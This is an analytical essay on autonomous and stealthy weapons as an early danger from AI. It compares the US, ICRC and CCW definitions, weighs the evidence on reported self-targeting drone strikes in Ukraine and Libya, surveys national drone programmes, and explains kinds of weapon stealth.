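# Autonomous and stealthy weapons as an early danger from AI

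## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Writers on AI risk often name autonomous weapons among AI's first serious dangers, because a machine can find and attack a target without general or superhuman intelligence. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still decides to launch it or switch it on, and usually decides where to send it and what kind of target it should attack. The machine then selects the particular tank, radar or soldier and when to hit it. Campaigners against such weapons call them killer robots, while diplomats prefer "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Neither name fits very well, since some of these weapons are guns fixed to a ship's deck that only shoot down missiles.

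Autonomous weapons have killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 strike near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten drones attacked a field and killed at least two soldiers whom software had picked out.

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts holds the discussions and decides by consensus, so any one state can block a result. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a paragraph describing lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP reported had the backing of 128 countries (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the paragraph "a working characterization" in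 a session that the UN transcribed, and it is not a legal definition. In November the treaty's member states declined to open negotiations on binding rules (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

### The machine's share of an attack

In any attack, someone or something has to search an area, notice an object, work out what it is, keep track of it, decide to strike it, and strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that watches over the laws of war, calls two of these tasks the critical functions, namely selecting a target and applying force to it. A weapon is autonomous if it does both by itself, regardless of who or what does the other tasks.

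When people call a drone autonomous, they often mean only that it flies itself. It may take off, hold its height, avoid trees and find its way home after losing its radio link, while a person watches the video and decides on every strike. By contrast, a sea mine has no engine and perhaps no computer, but nobody chooses the ship that sets it off. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is.

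Engineers automated the tasks of an attack one at a time, over decades. The think tank CNAS (2021) traces this process through American air defence. SAGE, a computer network of the late 1950s, turned reports from radars around the United States into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed its operators which defences could reach them. The operators then gave the order. Later the system could send updates to the defending units without a person relaying them. The American armed forces eventually fielded weapons that performed all the tasks themselves.

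Military writers describe a person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack. A weapon can move between these positions. A sailor can turn a switch to go from approving each shot to watching the gun fire, and jamming that cuts a drone's radio link can put its operator out of the loop without anyone having decided on it. The term "on the loop" covers both a supervisor with ten minutes to think and one with two seconds.

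### Three definitions

Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon to a 2012 Pentagon policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition expressly includes supervised weapons, whose operators can override them, as the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* notes. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little because, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the directive defines an operator as a person.

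The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The annotated copy by Scharre (2023) shows that the directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force. However, it explicitly exempts some things that its definition would otherwise include, such as mines and cyber tools. The directive is an internal policy on design, testing and review, and it does not ban any class of weapon.

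The ICRC's definition, in use since 2021, is shorter and broader. It covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In the ICRC's account, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as a shape, a heat signature or a radio emission. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it is or exactly when and where the strike will happen. A weapon can fit this description without using AI or killing anyone.

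*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats the American and Red Cross wordings as variants of a single predominant view, which is fair as far as the central idea goes. Paragraph 25 of the CCW group's report departs further from that view. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that must be able to identify, select and engage a target, whereas the other definitions list only two tasks. The engagement must result in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system.

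States disagreed over whether a weapon must also identify targets on its own to count as autonomous. In 2025 the draft had only "select and engage", and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, listed the word "identify" among the most debated issues of that week's session. The next draft restored the word, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The word matters because each task that a weapon must perform alone in order to count is one more task that a state can give to a person, or say it has given to a person, to stay outside the rules. For example, if analysts list vehicle types and the weapon finds and strikes vehicles on the list, a government could argue that people did the identifying.

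Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* objected to combining three required tasks with a limit to lethal systems, and reported that Switzerland was "very sceptical" of a scope that narrow. The chair, In den Bosch, answered part of this objection when he explained the final text. He told the group that everything in the paragraph depends on what a system is capable of, including the manner of the attack, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A weapon built to destroy equipment would therefore count if it can also kill. On the identification problem, he similarly said that a system still counts when people name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to attack. But these are the chair's recorded understandings, and a government that dislikes them will point to the text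 alone.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce the paragraph's scope. The wording was still under negotiation when the group met at the end of August.

### Five test cases

The three definitions classify the easy cases the same way but differ on some familiar weapons. Where a text does not name a weapon, the entry below is an interpretation of its wording.

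| Case | US directive | ICRC | CCW paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | No, exempt by name | Yes | Unclear |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | Yes, human-supervised | Yes | Probably |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with last-mile guidance | No, semi-autonomous | No | No, unless it can change targets |
| Software that recommends targets | No | No | Not alone, perhaps as a component |

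An anti-vehicle mine explodes when a vehicle sets off its sensor. The soldier who laid it knows where it will explode but not when or whom it will hit, which is enough to meet the Red Cross definition. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) likewise lists mines among the autonomous weapons already in use. A mine would seem to meet the American definition too, but the directive exempts mines. Whether a mine fits the CCW paragraph depends on the meaning of "identify". A sensor triggered by weight distinguishes a truck from a pedestrian in a thin sense, but it responds the same way to a tank and a school bus, so one can reasonably deny that it identifies anything. States already regulate mines under a separate part of the CCW, so they have had little reason to settle the point.

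Close-in defence guns are a warship's last protection against incoming missiles. The American Phalanx, in service since about 1980, finds and tracks missiles by radar. In automatic mode it opens fire by itself, because a crew could not approve each shot in the seconds available, but sailors supervise it and can stop it. The Pentagon has always treated such guns as acceptable autonomous weapons. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allows human-supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets. It is less clear whether the guns count as autonomous weapons under the CCW paragraph, since shooting down a missile kills nobody. The chair's reading mostly removes this doubt, because a gun that can destroy a missile can also destroy an aircraft with a pilot in it.

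The same gun also has a mode in which a sailor approves the shot. The American definition uses the phrase "can select" and the CCW paragraph uses "capable of", which suggests that the gun is still an autonomous weapon even when a person controls every round. The ICRC definition is based on what a weapon does, so it fits the gun only in automatic mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* narrows this difference by interpreting the American directive to require that a weapon be both able and authorised to choose its targets.

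A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, looks for the emissions of air-defence radars. Its user picks the area and the kind of target, and the Harpy destroys whichever radar is transmitting when it passes, which may be one the user did not know existed. All three definitions cover it, and it closely fits the CCW chair's distinction because people choose a class of targets and the machine selects one within that class. It is the clearest of the five cases, although it involves little that anyone would now call AI.

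With last-mile guidance, an operator selects a truck on the video feed and locks the drone onto it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, software steers the drone the rest of the way. Because a person selected the truck, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the US definition. Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its link could not attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The drone isn't autonomous under the Red Cross definition either, since its user knows the target and almost exactly when and where the strike will happen.

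But if the software loses the truck behind some trees and locks onto a similar one when the view clears, that drone is capable of selecting a target, whatever its operator intended, even though it looks exactly like the other one from the outside. Targets chosen as a group raise a related difficulty. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "discrete group of potential targets", but according to Just Security it is unclear how broad such a group can be. The CCW chair interpreted a similar phrase in his own text to mean a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. On that reading, "those six vehicles on the road" is a human selection, while "any tank in the valley" leaves the selection to the machine. An order to attack a column seen an hour ago, which may since have mixed with other traffic, falls somewhere between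 the two.

Software that recommends targets is a type of decision-support system, which advises people but does not itself attack. SAGE was an early example. Modern systems search intercepted messages, images and other data and propose people or buildings to strike. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza. None of the definitions treats this software on its own as an autonomous weapon, because a person has to act on its recommendations. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reached that conclusion about the CCW group's draft wording, but also noted the argument that the same talks should cover these systems because they raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns.

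The final wording, "operating together", may have reopened the question of what counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this excluded things that merely help, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. If one sensor in a network spots a vehicle, a program elsewhere assesses it and the nearest launcher fires, the program might count as part of an autonomous weapon, and that weapon's parts might change from one attack to the next. The chair told states that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts it, and the network example is a good reason to. Even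 on Sari's reading, however, the program counts only when it feeds a weapon that attacks without human intervention. If an officer approves each strike after a twenty-second look at the screen, the whole system falls outside the definition.

### Why the line matters

Under the Red Cross definition, autonomous weapons are old. Mines have been killing people whom no commander selected for well over a century, and ships have carried guns that fire on their own for more than forty years. The Bakhmut strike may have been the first in which autonomous drones killed people, but other autonomous weapons had done so long before. A ban on the whole category would outlaw defences that most large warships carry, and no naval power would sign it. People who define the category broadly therefore tend to ask for bans on only part of it. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026),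 for instance, argues for banning autonomous weapons directed against people.

Other governments have defined the term much more narrowly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, France and Italy held in 2017 that it referred only to future technology, while Egypt said it could include existing systems. British military doctrine of the same year reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, and classed simpler machines as automated. The features listed in China's 2018 paper to the CCW included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so an off switch would be enough to exclude it. Under such definitions, none of the five cases above would clearly qualify, and a state could accept a complete ban without giving up anything it owned or was likely to build.

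New autonomous weapons differ from older ones mostly by degree. A drone that recognises vehicles in a camera image does the same job as the Harpy, but with a better sensor and against many more kinds of target. A narrow definition has the reasonable aim of leaving alone defensive systems that have caused few complaints and concentrating on what is new, but it has to draw a sharp line through a gradual change. A broad definition with different rules for different uses handles this better.

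A broad definition can lead people to mistake evidence about one weapon for evidence about another. A ship's gun fires over open water at objects moving faster than any civilian aircraft, while a trained crew watches. A cheap drone searching for infantry in a half-abandoned village meets the same definition, but forty years of experience with the gun provides very little evidence about how often the drone will kill a farmer.

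## What autonomous weapons can do and who is building them

Most public knowledge about cheap drones that find their own targets comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both armies use many drones that steer themselves for the last few seconds of an attack, and both have reportedly tested drones that also choose what to hit. There is no public evidence that either army uses self-targeting drones on a large scale. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would be on it within the next few years.

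### Why jamming favours autonomy

An ordinary strike drone needs one radio signal to carry video from its camera to the pilot and another to carry the pilot's commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Because radio weakens with distance, a jammer beside the target can overpower the signal from a pilot many kilometres away. The drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot near the end of the flight, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

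Armies can get around jamming without letting the drone choose its own targets. A pilot can control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, but the drone then has to carry and unwind kilometres of it. The crew can also program in a target's coordinates before launch, which works against a building but not against a truck that has since driven away. Both sides jam satellite navigation as well, so some drones find their way by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already did this in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

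Last-mile guidance, the most widespread form of AI at the front in Ukraine, lets a drone pursue a moving target after losing its signal, because the software needs no further commands once the pilot has marked a vehicle. By January 2026, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), both armies were using drones that sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack alone. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) also described Ukrainian units using drones that could keep going through jamming.

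However, the pilot must see the target before the link fails. If jammers cover the whole area, or the target is beyond radio range, the pilot can't mark it. A drone that picks its own target avoids this limit. Its makers train software on thousands of images of a category, such as military trucks, and the drone then searches its own video for a match. It needs no radio, and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua observed that an enemy can neither jam nor take over a drone that has no antenna and sends no signal. Maksym Savanevskyi's explainer on AI guidance, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026), warns that electronic warfare may be losing its effect.

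Jamming is the main pressure towards autonomy, but there are others. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets. Drones that need no pilot avoid this risk, and an army short of trained people can launch more of them. A drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to detect, which is one form of stealth.

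A drone with last-mile guidance already carries a camera and a computer that can analyse images, so enabling it to choose targets may require little more than new software. But choosing a target is a much harder task than following one. Following a truck that a person has marked mostly means tracking the same patch of the image as it moves. To find its own target, the drone has to identify a truck anywhere in a landscape, from any angle and in any light, and then determine whether it belongs to the enemy.

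### The test near Bakhmut

The account of the 2024 strike near Bakhmut, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites as a case of autonomous killing, comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made his account public on 10 June 2026. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) summarised Ars Technica's coverage of the story.

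According to Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian team programmed ten quadcopters to fly to the front line and switch to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target within a set area. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." People later flew ordinary drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and one truck.

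Nobody has confirmed this, although Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, called it the first confirmed death caused by a fully autonomous weapon. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with no reason to play down Ukrainian technology, noted in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence. The researcher Gerald Mako reports in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test either. Mako places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town just west of Bakhmut.

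Artillery, mines and piloted drones were killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar every day in the middle of 2024, so something else could have killed these men. The team had no video of the strikes and inferred from what it saw later that its own drones were responsible. It may well be right, since people who had just sent ten armed drones into a small area would know where to look. But even then, we don't know what the software recognised, if anything, or what happened to the other drones, because the reported hits account for perhaps three of the ten. InternetUA also notes that nobody knows how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots.

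Kokhanovskyy sells drones and might gain from the publicity, but he was admitting to something that the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules forbid, which is an odd thing to invent. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same coverage said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a former defence ministry employee who studies Ukraine's military AI, told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that people at the front considered themselves "so far from real killer robots". Neither his account nor her impression contradicts a one-off test by somebody else, because an army can carry out one such test and still be a long way from using the weapon routinely.

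### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone called a Molniya exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. In their account, operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

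*NYT* (2026), from the Russian news site Meduza, sets out the Ukrainian reasoning. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Inside the wreckage, investigators found small commercial computers made by the American chip company Nvidia. The data was not encrypted, so they could see pictures of the terrain along the route. They also said they could read code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

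These pieces of evidence do not all support the same conclusion. The missing antenna and radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone or could have called it off, but both would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The terrain pictures show only how it navigated. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the module is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Kramer also reports that such modules have turned up in several types of Russian weapon, and last-mile guidance needs a computer too.

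The code is therefore the only direct evidence that the drone could select a target, and it was described by Ukrainian officials, who have good reason to draw attention to a frightening new Russian weapon. Kramer's colleagues photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, several specialists examined physical remains from a series of similar attacks and reached the same conclusion. Outsiders could in principle check their work, which nobody can do with the Bakhmut test.

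The strike is also a less clear example of machine killing than the headlines suggest. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) links the drone's choice of target to the three deaths, but the two may have had little to do with each other. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) similarly reports that it struggled to get round a building and missed. On this account, the software did not select the three people who died, and the drone never reached whatever target the software had selected. A badly flown piloted drone could have killed them in the same way.

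It is debatable whether such a drone selects its target in the sense the definitions require. People had already chosen the petrol station. If the software looked for a tank only within that site, it arguably just chose where to hit a target that a person had selected. If it would have attacked any similar tank it saw along the way, it was an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. The Ukrainian account suggests that people chose the site and the software chose the object, but it doesn't establish how far from the site the software could select a target.

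Claims that the strike was the first of its kind need similar care. Bondar claimed only that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), a short report for Semafor, broadened this to the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That is wrong under the Red Cross definition, because Russian mines had been killing people throughout the war.

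### The disputed Libyan case

Mako suggests that the Bakhmut test, if real, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people, but a UN panel of experts on Libya had published a similar report five years earlier, in March 2021. The panel described fighting in 2020 in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli used armed drones and loitering munitions to pursue the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. These weapons included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

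Many news articles reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not claimed this. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and it gave no evidence that any particular one had been flying in autonomous mode. STM replied that an operator has to approve an attack. The drone may have been able to attack by itself even if its users in Libya steered it by hand, and the published evidence doesn't show which way they used it. Libya is therefore the weakest of the three cases, although for years it was the most famous.

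### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Witnesses to a drone strike usually can't tell whether a pilot, a last-mile program or a self-targeting program steered the drone, because they see it arrive and explode in each case. The explosion destroys much of the evidence, and a weapon that transmits nothing back leaves no video or operator's log for an investigator to request. Mako notes that this makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny.

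Recovered software helps investigators mostly by showing what a drone could do. Many weapons, such as ships' guns, have more than one mode, so investigators also need to know which mode was on during a particular flight. The best evidence would be an intact computer with both the recognition software and the settings for that mission, which independent engineers could run and test. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could read what they recovered only because the Russians had carelessly left it unencrypted. A military that wants to hide how its drones choose targets can encrypt the software and settings on future drones.

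The people who know what happened also have motives to misreport it. A manufacturer may exaggerate what its software can do to win customers. An army that has promised to keep people in control may call a drone that picks its own targets semi-autonomous, while its enemy may call an ordinary guided drone a killer robot. Some of these motives lead to exaggeration and others to concealment, so nobody can say whether the few public cases overstate or understate how often machines have chosen their targets. The Bakhmut test became public two years later, and only because someone involved decided to talk about it.

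### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has made drones the centre of its war effort. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports figures from an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister for six months until his dismissal in July 2026. He said that drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front, and that the share of Ukraine's weapons procurement budget spent on drones and other new technology rose from 60 to 90 per cent while he was minister. Fedorov is the country's best-known champion of drones and was defending his own policy, so the figures may be too high. They also cover every kind of drone, and a person chose the target in the great majority of those attacks.

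In the same interview, Fedorov said that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. The drone was not yet in mass production. According to Meduza, no deaths from these strikes had been reported by late August. Fedorov's account has fewer details than Kokhanovskyy's, but it is better evidence of Ukrainian testing because he is a former minister speaking openly about a programme he had overseen.

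The statement is hard to reconcile with Ukrainian defence ministry rules. UNITED24 Media reports that these prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, though it also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The rules may govern routine use and leave room for tests, or the people running the tests may not have felt bound by them. Either way, the rules don't reliably show what Ukrainian engineers are developing.

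Ukraine's declared plans are for less controversial machines. Fedorov told Resilience Media that the ministry wanted machine vision and AI on all frontline drones, so that robots instead of people would hold the front line. Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, are further along. UNITED24 Media reports that they make nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills, with success rates as high as 95 per cent when AI assists. Kokhanovskyy is now also building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An interceptor that makes a mistake over open country is much less likely to kill a bystander than a drone searching for trucks, so interceptors may be the first fully autonomous weapons that armies accept in large numbers.

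In an interview summarised by razomua.media, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and argued that they would protect the countries that had them. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) describes the race to build them as worldwide. Some Ukrainian generals have called Fedorov's ideas fanciful or naive. Fedorov conceded that his dismissal could slow the programme, but he didn't expect it to stop.

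Russia is also adding AI to its drones, including the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that it launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. Earlier Shaheds mostly flew to fixed coordinates. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that, according to Frontliner, identifies and selects its own targets. Frontliner describes the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, in similar terms.

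The V2U appeared at the front nine months before the Zaporizhzhia strike, so if the description is correct, Russia was already sending self-targeting drones into combat in 2025. But the description comes from Ukraine, which shot the drone down, and an interception doesn't show how many Russia had built or whether any had ever found a target. Ukraine also says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 by attacking petrol stations and military recruitment offices. The attacks came in waves, and some drones failed to explode, as one would expect of a weapon still under development.

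The Molfar and AIN investigation, published in November 2026, gives some idea of who does this work. In 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatross told the defence ministry about talks with AI developer Stanislav Ashmanov's team on guidance for small piloted drones. Researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology worked on image processing and navigation without satellites, and one later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles. According to the investigation, weapons that navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and keep going after losing their link are already in use. The investigation relies on Ukrainian intelligence reports for its claims about drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets.

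### The United States and the war with Iran

The largest budget figures for the American programme are requests, not money it has received. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Replicator stalled amid criticism from Congress, and that the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The office received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated as an increase of more than 24,000 per cent. DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the total request for drones and defences against them at $75 billion.

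A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $54.6 billion budget request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance, training and supporting equipment. Much of the money would therefore go on remotely piloted machines and on keeping them working. The figures do not show how much would go on weapons that select their own targets.

The Pentagon is also unlikely to get most of it. According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on 23 November that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for it. The ordinary spending bills contain far less. The House Appropriations Committee offered the office $1 billion, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's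 *Defense, 2027* describes an additional $3 billion, spread across the armed services. Even the House figure is more than four times what the office received in 2026, so the programme is still growing quickly.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, has also announced a new military command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the budget. For now, the American military keeps a person in the decision to attack, except with defensive weapons such as the Phalanx. Mako writes that in current American plans AI may help to detect, identify and rank targets, while a human keeps authority over the final decision. He describes the AI used in the 2026 war with Iran as assistance with targeting, and contrasts it with the Bakhmut test, where the machine had the final decision. He gives no example from the war with Iran of a weapon that chose its own target.

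### China, Israel and Turkey

China reveals little about its programmes, so outsiders depend on parades, trade shows and state media. The state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small drones together in 2017, and the army displayed several kinds of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. Such advertisements don't prove that the drones work or that the Chinese army has bought them. China has the factories to produce such weapons in very large numbers, but there is no public case of a Chinese drone choosing and killing a person.

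Israel has sold autonomous weapons for longer than any of the others. It sold the radar-hunting Harpy to several foreign buyers, including China. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, can also attack under the control of an operator, who watches through a camera and can call off the strike. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2020. The more advanced weapon gave people a larger role in the attack. Customers wanted to attack vehicles as well as radars, and identifying a vehicle through a camera takes more judgment than identifying a radar by its signal.

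Turkey makes the Kargu-2 and is a major exporter of larger armed drones. The best known of these, the Bayraktar TB2, has a remote crew that chooses its targets. None of the three countries publishes a separate budget for autonomous weapons to compare with the American request.

### What still keeps people involved

Law and policy restrain armies to some degree, but armies also have practical reasons to keep a person choosing the target. The most important is the difficulty of telling friend from foe. Russia and Ukraine inherited many of the same Soviet vehicles, and soldiers of both armies look much alike from above, especially when they are muddy or under trees. A pilot can ask another unit whose truck is on the road, or notice which direction it came from. InternetUA notes that sending drones to attack anything in an area takes careful planning and risks killing one's own soldiers or civilians.

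Searching also gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that recognition software wrongly accepts one harmless object in a hundred. If a drone examines 200 harmless objects during a flight and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is about 87 per cent. The real figures are secret and vary with the terrain, but the example shows why software that works well once a pilot has marked a target can be dangerous when it has to search alone. For the same reason, a test in a nearly empty strip of the front line is a poor guide to how the same drone would behave in a town.

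Decoys exploit the same weakness. Both armies put out dummy vehicles and guns, which LB.ua discusses as a defence against AI guidance. Decoys fool human pilots too, but a pilot who has wasted one drone on a wooden gun can warn the others. Drones that run the same software and share no information may all make the same mistake until someone updates the software.

Cost is a weaker restraint. The computers in the Russian drones sell for a few hundred dollars, about as much as a whole cheap piloted drone, so adding one can roughly double the price. Whether this is worthwhile depends on jamming. In an invented example, a piloted drone costs $500 and gets through one time in five, so each hit costs $2,500. A self-targeting drone that costs $900 and gets through half the time costs $1,800 per hit. But if half of its hits are on decoys or the wrong vehicles, each useful hit costs $3,600, and the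 army would do better with piloted drones. Commanders face the same trade-off in practice, and heavier jamming or better recognition software would each make the self-targeting drone more attractive.

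## What makes a weapon stealthy, and how autonomy helps

A stealthy weapon may be hard to detect, hard to track or hard to attribute to an attacker, and autonomy helps with some of these much more than with others. People often describe autonomous weapons as stealthy because a drone that picks its own targets can fly in radio silence.

### Four kinds of stealth

A stealthy weapon has a low signature, meaning that it gives sensors little to detect. The signature may be a radar echo, heat that an infrared camera registers or, for a submarine, noise that sonar picks up. A low signature shortens the range at which sensors can detect the weapon, but doesn't make it invisible. In the simplest textbook case, a radar's range varies with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so an aircraft that reflects a ten-thousandth as much energy as another is detectable at a tenth of the distance, say 30 kilometres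 instead of 300. Halving the range requires a sixteenfold cut in the echo, which helps to explain why stealth aircraft cost so much.

A small drone flying near the ground is hard to distinguish from clutter. A radar may be able to pick up its echo, but it also picks up echoes from birds, treetops and passing cars, so the defender has to work out which of many faint objects is a weapon. A more sensitive radar doesn't solve this by itself, because it detects more birds too.

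A weapon can also be stealthy because it is hidden where nobody is looking until it is used, such as in a warehouse, in a lorry or on the seabed. It may have no special design, and it may be easy to see once it attacks.

Even when an attack is obvious, the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. In 1984 mines damaged more than a dozen ships in the Red Sea. Suspicion fell on Libya, but no government ever proved who had laid them. Autonomy can help an attacker stay anonymous, since there is no pilot to capture and no radio signal to trace. But an autonomous weapon has to carry more of its instructions on board, which investigators can recover. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia got their information about the Russian drones from the computers in the wreckage. In an open war between neighbours, the victim seldom doubts who attacked, so attribution matters less than in peacetime.

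Whether a weapon was developed in secret is a separate question from whether it is hard to detect. China's GJ-11 stealth drone appeared at a parade in 2019 and an air show in 2021, and the air force announced in November 2025 that it had entered service, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). The drone is publicly known but may still be hard to find on radar. Perimeter was the reverse case, a partly automated system that the Soviet Union reportedly built to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that the Soviets did not tell the Americans about it, which seems odd for a deterrent. Former Soviet officers explained that it was meant to reassure their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning.

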